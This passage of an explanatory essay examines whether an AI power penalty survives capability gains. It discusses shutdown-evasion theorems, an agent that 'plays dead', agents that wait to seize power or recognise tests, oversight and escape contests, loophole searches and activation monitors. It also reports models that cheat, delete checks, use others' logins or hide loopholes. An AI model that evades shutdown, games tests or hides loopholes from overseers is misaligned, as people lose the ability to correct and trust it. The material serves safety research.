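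Their theorem for highly capable agents concerns policies that come within ε of the highest attainable reward. Suppose that every such policy in the old environment reaches a safe state within 100 steps on average. If the new environment is close enough to the old one, every policy within ε/2 of the highest reward attainable there reaches a safe state within 101 steps on average.

The theorem also requires the safe states in the new environment to be isolated, meaning that no other state closely resembles them. Without this condition, an arbitrarily small change can destroy safety. Gunter and colleagues show this with an agent that plays dead. They add a state that is very close to being off, because the agent earns almost nothing there and has only a tiny chance of returning to work at each step. Every action that used to switch the agent off now leads to this state, and no nearly optimal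 policy ever reaches the real off state.

In a toy world with ten states, a discount factor of 0.99 and an ε of 0.1, the construction needs the chance of returning to be below one in 100,000 per step. An engineer who watched the agent for 1,000 steps would have at least a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The equivalent under a power penalty would be a state where the agent seems to have given up its power but can take it back later.

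Gunter and colleagues' other theorem covers a fixed policy that responds smoothly to its input, such as a language model after training. The model turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a small change in the embedding can change the probabilities of the model's actions only by a limited amount. Safety is now the probability that the agent eventually shuts down. The size of a change to the environment depends on how far the embeddings move and how much the transition probabilities shift. If the change is small enough, the loss of safety is less than its size multiplied by

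1/(1 − r) × (1 + 1/(1 − r)) × (number of safe states)

Here r is roughly the probability that an agent on its way to shutdown is still running one step later. With one safe state and an r of 0.9, the multiplier is 110, so a change of size 0.0001 lowers the probability of shutdown by less than 1.1 percentage points. With an r of 0.99, the multiplier is 10,100, and the limit for the same change is more than 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. The guarantee is weakest for agents that work for a long time before they stop.

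Both definitions of safety are also weak. An agent that resists shutdown at first but later allows it counts as safe, even if it does great harm in between. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of switching off at each step also counts as safe, whatever else it does, because it will stop after a million steps on average. Gunter and colleagues warn that the changes their theorems permit may be too small to matter in practice.

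### Whether greater capability is a small change

The theorems compare two environments, while the factory's engineers want to compare two agents. The theorem about near-optimal policies is closer to what they need than it may seem, because it covers every policy within ε of the best, no matter how clever the agent that finds it is. Gunter and colleagues suggest applying the theorem to systems that improve while their setting stays similar.

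However, the theorem assumes that every near-optimal policy in the old environment is safe, and tests on a weaker agent don't establish that. Suppose the theorem covers policies that earn at least 95% of the highest attainable reward, and the human-level agent earns 60%. Its policy isn't covered, so a year of its good behaviour doesn't directly support the assumption. If the penalty has a loophole that this agent never found, some near-optimal policy was already unsafe, and the theorem never applied to the factory.

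If engineers instead treat the successor's new abilities as new actions, the distance formula no longer works, because it compares the same actions in both environments.

The theorem about language models holds for one fixed policy, and a successor from a new training run has a different one. Gunter and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps learning can still count as having a fixed policy if the state includes its memory and its changing parameters. Its later, more capable states may then be far from any that the engineers tested. They suggest that future work measure change by KL divergence. This could allow a language model to be compared before and after further training, which would be much closer to what the engineers need.

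Greater capability can also make the test environment less similar to real use. As a model gets better at distinguishing the two, its embeddings of test inputs and real inputs move further apart. Engineers can measure that distance directly, so they would at least see it growing.

### The arithmetic of thirty steps

Suppose that thirty steps lead from the human-level agent to a superintelligent one, and that each step has a 0.98 probability of preserving the penalty's effect. If nobody tests the penalty along the way, the probability that its effect survives all thirty steps is 0.98^30, or about 0.55. To raise that to 0.95, each step would need a probability of about 0.998.

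Taking smaller steps reduces the total risk only if the risk of each step shrinks faster than its size. If halving the size of each step also halves its risk, sixty steps that each succeed with probability 0.99 again have a 0.55 chance of all succeeding. If halving a step cut its risk to a quarter, that chance would be 0.74. The theorem about language models gives no reason to expect the risk to fall that fast, because its limit on the loss of safety is proportional to the size of the change.

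The theorem about near-optimal policies also weakens when engineers apply it repeatedly. Each application halves ε, so after thirty steps ε is about a billionth of its original size, and the theorem covers only policies that close to optimal. Gunter and colleagues note that smaller changes would reduce ε by less each time. But the theorem sets no minimum size for the changes it permits, so a series of permitted changes might never add up to the total change the engineers want.

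The figure of 0.55 also assumes that every penalty has the same chance of surviving each step. Suppose instead that half of all penalties are certain to survive every step, and the rest have a 0.96 chance at each. The average chance of surviving the first step is still 0.98, but the average chance of surviving all thirty is 0.65. As with the break points, the result depends on how the engineers think the risk is distributed.

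Testing after each step can make a much larger difference. Suppose the engineers catch some fraction of the failures, and each time go back to the previous agent and make a repair that works.

| Failures caught | Remaining risk per step | Chance of surviving thirty steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| Half | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.002 | 0.94 |
| 99% | 0.0002 | 0.99 |

Moving in small steps works only if the engineers can see when the penalty fails. If an agent under a broken penalty recognises nine in ten tests and behaves well in those, the engineers catch at most 10% of failures, and the chance of surviving thirty steps is at most 0.58.

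The engineers must also be able to undo the failures they catch. Suppose they can do so only for the first twenty steps. If their tests catch 90% of failures, the penalty has a 0.96 chance of still working after those twenty steps, but the last ten still have their full risk, so the overall chance is 0.79. If the first irreversible step has a risk of 0.3 instead of 0.02, the overall chance is 0.56, about the same as with no testing and a risk of 0.02 at every step.

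### The step that nobody can undo

Yudkowsky and Soares think there must be an irreversible step, however smooth the path to it. Yudkowsky had already written in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book, he and Soares divide AI development into the periods before and after an AI could kill everyone if it tried. People can learn from an AI's failures in the first period, and all the testing takes place then, but the methods have to work in the second.

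They compare this to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of your country. You could first make him the mock dictator of your town and see whether he abuses his power. But a real dictator can order the army to intimidate parliament, which is very different from abusing pretend powers in front of townspeople who can still beat him up.

Steadily growing ability can produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose the factory agent knows of a loophole that might let it seize the wire industry. To the agent, honest work is worth 0.9, a successful seizure is worth 10, and a failed attempt is worth −1. If the chance of success is p, the expected value of an attempt is 10p − (1 − p), which exceeds 0.9 once p passes about 0.173. The agent's chance of success may rise by only a percentage point a month, yet it works honestly when p is 0.17 and tries to seize the industry when p is 0.18.

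In this example the first attempt fails about four times in five, so the engineers will probably get a warning and can repair the penalty. But suppose the agent would lose 100 by failing, because it would give up a long and valuable future. It then waits until p is about 0.92, and its first attempt will probably succeed. The engineers' chance of getting a warning depends on how much the agent would lose by failing, how accurately it judges its own chances, and how much p rises from one agent to the next. If the penalty has no loophole and makes the seizure worth less than honest work at every value of p, the agent never tries. But agents whose chances are still too low don't try under a faulty penalty either, so the engineers can't tell whether the penalty is sound by watching them.

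Engineers could try to convince a weaker agent that it has a real chance to seize power, and train it not to take that chance. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this works only on an AI dumb enough to be fooled. An AI that has built a weapon and understands it in detail is in a different position from one that has only been told it has a weapon. They accept that a good theory of how AI systems think could help engineers predict what an AI would do with a real opportunity. But nobody could fully test that theory before relying on it, and the AI's mind may change a great deal as it becomes superintelligent.

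They compare such a theory to Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions for centuries but would have been wrong about cargo sent to distant planets at close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. This is a good reason to take unexplained anomalies in a penalty's test results seriously, even after thousands of successes.

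The example also supports small steps, though. Scientists who launched a series of ever faster probes would have seen Newton's laws fail gradually. A probe's true momentum exceeds the Newtonian figure by 0.5% at a tenth of the speed of light, 15% at half, and 129% at nine tenths. Engineers could get a similar warning from small steps if a penalty fails slightly before it fails badly, but not if it fails all at once. There were some sudden shifts like that in the experiments with imperfect rewards.

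Some researchers who are hopeful about gradual progress also expect trouble around human level. According to Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks problems are particularly likely when AI systems become more powerful than people, because the range of actions open to them then expands radically. Leike and Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, agree that nobody has yet had to oversee systems smarter than humans.

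The engineers may not control the size of the steps either. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes examines Soares's prediction that an AI's abilities will one day carry over to many new fields at once but its good behaviour will not. Byrnes points out that a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month will come out knowing more mathematics without being taught, because they can produce ideas, pick out the good ones and build on them.

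Humans used the same abilities to invent contraceptives and video games, options that did not exist in the environment where they evolved. A factory agent with these abilities could give itself new options while it worked, and it might take several of the thirty steps before its next test. Byrnes thinks evolution is a poor analogy for AI training and finds some reasons for reassurance, but he is still mostly pessimistic.

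### What the earlier steps can teach

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he rejects the claim that people can learn nothing from experiments and failures before that try, and he thinks Yudkowsky often confuses the two.

The factory's engineers could learn whether the penalty gets better or worse as agents improve. After each step, they could work out how much power the agent's plans would actually give it and compare this with the gain the penalty measured. If the penalty detected 99% of the actual gain at the first step, 97% at the second and 94% at the third, they would have a strong reason to stop, even though no agent had yet done any harm. If the figure stayed at 99% for twenty steps, they would have some reason to expect it to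 hold at the next. They would learn much more from this comparison than from a record of passes, although it would cover only the plans they could find and understand.

A simple count of faults is harder to interpret. If four successive agents show 40, 20, 10 and 5 faults in the same tests, the penalty may be working better each time, or each agent may be recognising more of the tests as tests. Anthropic's sandbox results for Mythos 5.2 are ambiguous in the same way.

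Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares have made their theory impossible to test, because no observation of present systems can count against a theory that predicts disaster only from future superintelligent ones. They note that developers made language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by finding and fixing problems. The book also compares AI to captive dragons that will roast their owners once mature, however fast they grow. Barnett and colleagues reject this comparison because nobody has ever raised a dragon, so nobody knows whether slow growth would help.

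A theory that makes no predictions about present systems does deserve less confidence. But developers could correct every model from GPT-1 to GPT-5 after it failed. That record is good evidence that they can fix the faults they see, and much weaker evidence that they could get a model right the first time if they had to.

### Handing the later steps to AI systems

People might not have to take the later steps alone. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) discusses a plan that Leike and Ilya Sutskever led at OpenAI to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. They aimed to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research at human level, then have it solve the rest of the problem. Leike still favours this approach in *Alignment is not solved*. He argues that people could check the AI's work because alignment research is their own field, and that a human-level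 AI researcher could solve the problem if humans could.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says this may be necessary because safety research may fall behind if AI systems greatly speed up capabilities research while safety research still depends on slow and scarce humans. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he calls the AI researcher that Leike has in mind an "alignment MVP". He thinks automation could fail in many ways but that people should try extremely hard to make it work.

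*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), AI safety researcher Josh Clymer's reply to the book, combines this plan with small steps. Each generation of AI would align a slightly more capable successor, so no system would have to align one vastly smarter than itself. If people trust an AI with research tasks that take an expert twelve months, it might train another for tasks that take twenty-four. For example, it could set difficult forecasting questions about past events and withhold the answers, so that it could grade a successor that was better at forecasting.

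Clymer considers the objection that he has merely divided one huge change into many small ones. He replies that the work put into oversight would grow along with the AI systems' abilities, so no overseer would face a huge change. In the thirty-step calculation, this amounts to claiming that tests would catch as many failures at the last step as at the first.

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated this plan in their book, arguing that a merely human-level AI couldn't solve the alignment problem and that an AI smart enough to solve it would be too dangerous to trust. Clymer thinks the AI only needs to be reliable on year-long research tasks similar to those in its training. One of his readers replied that this takes the hardest part for granted. Claude still cheated on hour-long programming tasks whose results a program can check. It would be much harder to check whether a proposed change made an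 AI more obedient or helped it evade oversight.

A reader of Leike's post also objected that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose five independent reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a flaw in a new penalty. The chance that all five miss it is about 0.2%. If the reviewers are copies of one model and always miss the same flaws, that chance is still 30%.

The plan also conflicts with a power penalty. An AI that designs a more capable successor with the same goal greatly increases how much of that goal can be achieved, which is what the penalty is supposed to discourage. Engineers would have to lower λ for this work, exempt it from the penalty, or give it to an AI without one.

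One can favour small steps without the handover. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that an "AI scientist" will not solve AI safety and that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. If he is right about survival, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to give up their premise that the first failure after the gap is final.

They could also be right that some step is irreversible but wrong about how dangerous it is. They would then have to give up the premise that a real opportunity to take power makes an agent behave in ways no earlier test could predict. That premise would be false if a penalty correctly measured every gain in power and the agent really acted on the penalty.

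People who rely on small steps could likewise be right that progress is smooth but wrong about safety. They assume that whatever makes the penalty work on the last agent people can correct will also be true of the first agent they can't. That assumption is false if a faulty penalty restrains agents only while their chances of taking over are poor. Leike and Clymer must also assume that an AI that is trustworthy on work people can check will stay trustworthy on work they can't.

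## Evidence that would justify more confidence

Small steps help only if the tests along the way can expose a penalty that is going to fail, and some tests do this much better than others. The engineers at the paperclip factory can compare tests by how much more probable a result is if the penalty is robust than if it works now and breaks later. In the three-hypothesis calculation, repeated passes at human level left the odds of a robust penalty against one that breaks later at 2 to 5, so confidence in robustness could not rise above 0.29. Only evidence that favours the robust penalty over the other can raise it further.

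Suppose a robust penalty always passes a certain test, and the test exposes a share f of the penalties that would break later. The rest also pass, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of

1 / (1 − f)

| Share of later failures exposed (f) | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Confidence in robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 0.96 | 25 | 0.91 |

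Repeating a human-level test belongs in the top row. To be 90% confident, the engineers need evidence that would have exposed about 96% of the penalties due to fail. Nobody can measure this share, f, exactly, because that would take a set of penalties known to fail under a superintelligent agent. But people can argue about f for a particular test, and sometimes estimate it by planting faults and counting how many the test catches. Two tests that each expose half of the bad penalties have a combined ratio of 4 if they catch faults independently, but only 2 if they catch the same ones.

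### Proofs about the best possible policy

A superintelligent agent can come closer than a human-level one to the best policy under the penalised reward, but it can't do better than that policy. If engineers could prove that policy is safe, they would have much less need to know how capable the superintelligent agent is.

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, attempts such a proof for an objective that includes a version of AUP. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, studies a game in which the agent can act at once, propose an action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, a person either approves the action or switches the agent off. Neither of them sees everything. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores, listed here from the largest weight to the smallest:

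- Deference: 1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
- Switch access: a penalty for changing the probability that the off-switch works.
- Truthfulness: 1 if everything the agent tells the person is true, −1 otherwise.
- Impact: a penalty based on AUP.
- Task: the ordinary reward, which must lie between −B and B.

The impact penalty uses k auxiliary measures, each a number u between 0 and 1 that describes the state of the world:

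impact = (1/k) × Σ |E[u after inaction] − E[u after the action]|

The agent can't see the whole state, so it calculates both averages from its beliefs. Suppose the two measures are whether the off-switch works and whether the agent's values are unchanged. The agent believes the switch has a 0.99 probability of working if the agent does nothing and 0.59 if it acts, and that its values will stay the same either way. The impact is then 0.40/2, or 0.2. Turner's formula uses how well the agent could do if it pursued each auxiliary goal, whereas this one uses only how the world would score on each measure. It therefore registers a gain in wealth or influence only if a designer has included a measure of that.

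Nayebi chooses the weights so that no improvement in the task can make up for a loss on the safety scores. For impact, the condition is

impact weight > (2B / c) × task weight

where c is the smallest penalty above zero that the impact score can give. If B is 1, c is 0.1 and the task weight is 1, the impact weight has to exceed 20. At a weight of 21, even the smallest measured impact costs 2.1, which is more than the difference between the best and worst possible task results. A more rewarding harmful plan therefore can't outweigh the penalty, however ingenious the agent is. But a harmful plan with no measured impact still costs nothing at any weight.

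Nayebi's first theorem shows that in a single-round game, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the off-switch as likely to work as before, makes only true statements and has no measured impact. Within those limits, it does the task as well as possible. Since this holds for every optimal policy, better planning can't get around the limits within the game.

The second theorem allows for mistakes. It limits the probability of a safety failure to

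C × (planning error + 4 × objective error)

C depends on how far the weights exceed their minimum values. With weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1, C is about 11. An objective error of 0.001 allows a failure probability of up to 4.4%, and an error of 0.01 allows up to 44%. Nayebi's summary describes the error as a mean squared error, but the theorem limits the largest error across all situations. Tests on a weaker agent can show that the average error is small in the situations that agent reaches, but a superintelligent agent that looks for high scores may steer towards the situations where the error is largest.

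The theorem for many rounds needs much stronger conditions. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is the discount factor and the task weight is counted B times in the sum. The required ordering of the weights keeps the smallest margin below a fifth of that sum, so γ must be below 1/11. A point two steps away is then worth less than 0.01 now, whereas the agents in the gridworlds had a discount factor of 0.996. The limit on failure also grows more than elevenfold with each additional round. As stated, the theorem gives almost no reassurance about agents that plan for months, which are the ones people worry about.

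Other assumptions could fail because the agent is superintelligent:

- To prove that people benefit on average, Nayebi assumes that the overseer switches the agent off whenever its proposal looks worse than shutdown on the information available. A superintelligent agent may propose plans that nobody can assess. He expects the impact penalty to block true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes, which again makes everything depend on measuring impact correctly.
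- The same proof assumes that switching the agent off does no harm on average. That may be true of a new factory agent, but less so of one that has run a city's power supply for ten years.
- Any new agent that the first one creates inherits the same five scores. This excludes the second-agent trick by assumption, though the penalty uses the stepwise inaction baseline that makes the trick possible. A capable agent might get around the assumption by persuading a supplier to build the helper.

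Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave after somebody overwrites its values. Engineers may still be able to prove that a particular agent is safe. He also shows that a program can efficiently check a fixed number of steps, but an agent that waits until step 1,001 to misbehave will pass a check of 1,000 steps.

A proof that a penalty works should raise confidence less if researchers could often prove the same thing about penalties that fail. Suppose they could find a proof for half of all robust penalties, and for a fifth of those that later fail, because the failures lie outside the proof's assumptions. A proof would then have a likelihood ratio of 2.5 and raise confidence from 0.29 to 0.50. Nayebi's theorems probably deserve a lower ratio as evidence about the factory's successor, because their assumptions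 exclude some known loopholes. A proof that allowed for second agents, long plans and an overseer who can be outwitted would be much stronger evidence.

### Predicting the next result

Engineers can also train a series of agents, each more capable than the last, and write down their prediction for the next one before they test it. A correct prediction is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards, because some curve will fit almost any set of results.

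How much a test raises confidence depends heavily on what the engineers choose to predict. In the ten-step calculation, a pass at step 6 has a likelihood ratio of 1.25, because only one in five of the penalties still due to break would break at that step, so it raises confidence from 0.33 to 0.38. Suppose the engineers instead predict that the penalty will register between 97% and 99% of the agent's actual gain in power. A robust penalty falls in that range nine times in ten. Of the penalties that will break after step 6, half have already drifted out of the range, and the other half fall in it nine times in ten. A correct prediction then has a ratio of 2.5 and raises confidence to 0.56. The extra confidence depends entirely on the assumption that many penalties weaken visibly before they break, but some failures in the experiments with imperfect rewards were abrupt.

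Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, give another reason to measure quantities that vary smoothly. The number of correct answers on a test can jump with scale, even when the probability a model gives to those answers has been changing steadily. The researchers trained 255 language models with between 10^18 and 10^20 computing operations each. They first fitted the steady trend in probability, then worked out how probability translates into correct answers, and checked that second step on models from other developers.

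Their method compares two kinds of error as computing power F increases:

G(F) = g × F^d

G is the ratio of the two errors, g sets its starting level, and a positive d means the gap widens. The factory's engineers could use this ratio to compare the penalty's error on plans that gain power with its error on ordinary plans. If the ratio grew by 20% with every tenfold increase in computing power, it would be about two and a half times as large after five such increases.

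A ranking found in small models can also be wrong for larger ones. With one set of training data, Held and colleagues found that models did slightly better on Nigerian English than on Singaporean English below about 6 × 10^19 operations, but worse above that. The ranking of two versions of a penalty could reverse in the same way. On questions about risky behaviour, risks connected with capability and influence grew with scale while adversarial risks did not, a difference that a single average for "safety" would hide.

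The experiment should vary the strength of the attack as well as the size of the agent. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues, 2025) did this for language models that sort text into categories, varying model size, the computing power used to fool the models, and the computing power used to train them to resist. Larger models were not consistently harder to fool unless they had been trained to resist. Using more computing power for an attack steadily raised its success rate, even against models with that training.

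Howe and colleagues found that, for every model they studied, attacks improved faster than defences as both sides increased their effort. But they also found signs that larger trained models might give the defence an advantage in the long run. They would have missed this if they had varied only model size, only attack effort or only defence effort. An equivalent study of a power penalty would vary the agent's capability, the effort put into finding loopholes and the effort put into repairing them. A robust penalty would have to keep restraining the agent as all three grew.

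Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker models can oversee stronger ones. They set up four contests between an overseer and an opponent, and gave each model a score in each role using the Elo system from chess:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's score − overseer's score)/400))

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. The researchers then compared these scores with each model's general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots. They expected a model's skill at a contest to stay flat until it could play at all, then rise with general ability, and level off once it played perfectly.

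The fitted lines give estimates of how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points higher in general ability. The estimates assume that skill doesn't level off, and they allow intermediate models to take over as overseers if that improves the odds.

| Contest | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
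| Debate | Judge which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less impressive given that a judge who guessed would be right half the time. In the backdoor contest, the opponent's score rose more steeply with general ability than the overseer's did. Engels and colleagues examined the programs and found that more capable models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but were no better at hiding one. Engineers who find a trend in a penalty's failures should likewise check its cause before extending it to a superintelligent agent.

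These models also played their roles because a prompt told them to, and a model that acts out an escape in a story may behave differently when it has a real opportunity to escape. Engineers could adapt the design by treating the network that estimates power as the overseer and a planning agent as its opponent. They would count how often the agent finds a plan that gains a lot of power but that the network estimates will gain little, and then predict that rate for the next pair of network and agent.

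The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a test of predictions recorded in advance. Researchers had a new model, GPT-5.4, rewrite replies in real conversations that users had held with an earlier model. Before seeing any data from GPT-5.4's release, they recorded how often they expected it to show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across the four models in the study, when a rate changed significantly from one model to the next, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. However, only GPT-5.4's predictions were made in advance, and the researchers checked the other three models after the real results were known.

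This is a good procedure to copy, but it uses a model's behaviour in a simulation to predict that same model's behaviour in use. The factory's engineers need to predict a more capable agent's behaviour from a weaker one's, which is much harder. New models also do not always continue a favourable trend. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission. OpenAI cancelled the release.

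A series of correct predictions about whether the penalty will restrain increasingly capable agents can justify more confidence about the next level of capability. It is weaker evidence about much higher levels, including those where people can no longer correct the agent.

### Small worlds with unbeatable players

Engineers can study superhuman play in a simple enough environment without encountering a dangerous agent. Engels and colleagues checked their curves with a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and the first to reach 21 wins. A player who can always leave the count at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can't lose. The researchers asked language models to write programs that played the game, and the programs' skill stopped rising once the models had discovered this strategy, which even a superintelligence couldn't improve on.

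Like the original gridworlds, a better test would use a world small enough to solve, but it would give the agent more ways to gain power, such as hiring a helper, building a machine that watches it, or giving an overseer true but incomplete information. Engineers would compute the best policy under the penalty and check whether it took control. They would also train weaker agents of varying ability in the same world to see how capable an agent had to be to find each loophole.

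That second measurement could be very informative. If weak agents passed every test in a hundred such worlds, but the best policy took control in forty of them, the engineers would know how misleading the success of weak agents can be for this formula. If the best policy was safe in all hundred, they would have evidence that no amount of extra planning ability would make the penalty fail in those worlds.

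How well these results apply to the real factory depends on which loopholes the small worlds can contain. If they contain the ingredients for 60% of the loopholes that would defeat a penalty, passing every test has a likelihood ratio of 2.5. If they contain the ingredients for only 10%, the ratio is 1.1. Engineers can raise the share by adding features, but the number of possible states grows quickly. A world with 10 objects that can each be in 10 conditions has 10 billion states, and one with 20 such objects has 10^20. If a world is too large to solve, engineers can train a superhuman player for it, as developers did for Go, but they would know only that the player beats people. A better player might find a loophole it missed.

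A closed world also fixes the list of possible actions, so this kind of test is most useful for finding faults in the formula itself, such as a bad baseline or a badly chosen divisor. It can't show whether the penalty would register a kind of power that nobody thought to put into the simulation.

### Searching for loopholes

Engineers can use another system to search for loopholes in the penalty before an agent finds one. They would give the searcher the penalty's formula, a simulation of the factory, and a reward for any plan that gains a lot of real power with little measured penalty. Nobody would carry out the plans. The search can be considerably stronger than the agent it is meant to protect against, even if both use the same model, because the searcher can read the formula, replay the simulation and try millions of variations.

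Guided search matters because loopholes may be very rare. If one plan in a billion is a loophole, a random sample of a million plans has a 0.1% chance of including one. Guided search, which keeps improving the most promising plans, may find one much sooner, as a superintelligent agent would.

Engineers can estimate how well a search finds loopholes by planting some. They could put 50 known loopholes into copies of the formula, including the second-agent trick and the machine that monitors the agent, and count how many the searcher finds without being told. If it finds 45 of the 50 and then finds nothing in the real formula, the result roughly matches the 0.9 row in the table, with a ratio of 10. Those figures are probably too high, because the engineers can plant only the kinds of loophole that people already understand, and the one they most need to find may be of another kind.

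Howe and colleagues' result on attacks suggests that engineers should also record how the search's results change with the amount of computing used. A search that finds no loopholes with one day's computing may find some with a hundred days' worth. If each repair means that finding the easiest remaining loophole takes ten times as much computing, the penalty is improving. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that developers' effective computing power is also growing about tenfold a year, so one such repair a year would only keep pace.

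AI companies already run searches of this kind against other safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet from its training systems, break through security boundaries, or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI also uses agents to try to provoke a model into misbehaving, according to its *How we measure alignment*. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も* reports that these audits caught models using other people's login details, deleting checks that slowed their work, and inventing substitute data. OpenAI concedes that the audits can't show how often this misbehavior occurs in real use. That limitation matters less for a power penalty, because a superintelligent agent would need only one loophole.

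If an AI searcher shares the agent's goals, it may report minor loopholes and hide the best one. Engineers can partly check for this by planting faults and seeing whether the searcher reports them, but a searcher that recognises the planted faults may report those and still hide the rest. Engineers could reduce the risk by using simple search programs that have no long-term goals, or several unrelated models. They also need an independent measure of the agent's real power to compare with the penalty. In a simulation, they can count machines, money and copies of the agent, but its influence over people may be hard to measure.

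### Evidence from internal states

An agent that avoids power and one that expects to be watched are hard to tell apart by their behaviour, but researchers might be able to tell them apart by their internal states. A neural network processes information as long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can train a small classifier to recognise patterns in them, such as the pattern that tends to accompany deception.

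For a power penalty, the engineers would want to find the agent's internal estimate of how much power a plan would give it, and then change that estimate. If they raise it for a harmless plan and the agent drops the plan, the agent is probably using the estimate to decide. They should then repeat the experiment with kinds of power that were absent from training, such as the owner's trust. An agent that had learned only to avoid buying machines would not drop the plan in these cases. The engineers could also change the agent's internal estimate of whether it is being tested. If its restraint disappears when it believes nobody is checking, its clean record in tests is very weak evidence that it would be restrained elsewhere.

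Proofs about the formula don't establish whether training produced an agent that cares about the penalised reward, but these experiments would provide evidence. To test the method's reliability, one team could train agents with different hidden habits, and a second team could try to identify each habit from internal states alone. If the second team identified 18 of 20 habits, the engineers could roughly estimate f, but only for the kinds of habits the first team knew how to produce.

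Developers already use internal evidence for monitoring. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI runs classifiers on a model's activations at every token it produces and passes any concerns to automated investigators, which review the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and the system adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Outside researchers are starting to get access too. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) describes a November 2026 agreement under which Goodfire, which studies how neural networks work internally, will analyse OpenAI's models during training.

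Evidence about a successor has to meet a higher standard than a monitor, which only needs to notice trouble often enough to be useful. Current evidence falls short, partly because a classifier finds the patterns its makers trained it to find, and a successor from a new training run may represent the same idea differently. Errors also add up. If the models produce ten billion tokens a day, a classifier that wrongly flags one token in a million raises 10,000 false alarms daily. Raising its threshold would reduce false alarms but make it miss more real cases.

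Training can also make the evidence unreliable. If developers penalise a model whenever a classifier detects a bad intention, the model may learn to have the intention in a form the classifier misses. Similarly, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants automated graders kept from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to disguise it.

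The most serious limitation of internal evidence is that even a perfect reading of a human-level agent's mind can't reveal a loophole that only its successor will discover. If the agent has never thought of the second-agent trick, its activations contain no trace of it. Internal evidence can therefore count strongly against later failures caused by loopholes the agent is already hiding, but it provides no evidence against failures caused by loopholes it hasn't thought of, so it can't replace loophole searches or proofs.

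### A safety case for the penalty

The engineers eventually have to decide whether this evidence is enough to build the successor. In other industries, they would set out their reasons in a safety case. Anthropic, using a definition from the UK's AI Safety Institute, describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries and examines how AI developers should adapt it. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, and suggests that a safety case would ideally establish an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

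On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI treats a full safety case as a goal, because new and complex behaviour can emerge at each level of capability. Its guidelines cover cleaning training data, containment, monitoring and investigating incidents. They also ask developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set a rate at which further training is blocked. According to thezvi, the guidelines include written dissents and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. By November, OpenAI reported that it was using safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage.

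OpenAI's guidelines cover the training of AI models in general, not their deployment. A case for a power penalty would need more specific claims. Apollo Research's outside assessment, which thezvi also describes, is a useful template because it divides a broad worry into claims that evidence can contradict. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded OpenAI's models for working against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke this behavior, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

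The factory's engineers could start with the four claims they might be making when they say the penalty works, and add a fifth about stopping the successor.

| Claim | Main evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The best plans under the penalised reward do no serious harm | Proofs, exactly solved worlds, loophole searches | One loophole, or a proof that assumes the loophole away |
| The measured penalty tracks real power at the next level | Predictions confirmed across several levels | A gap that widens with capability |
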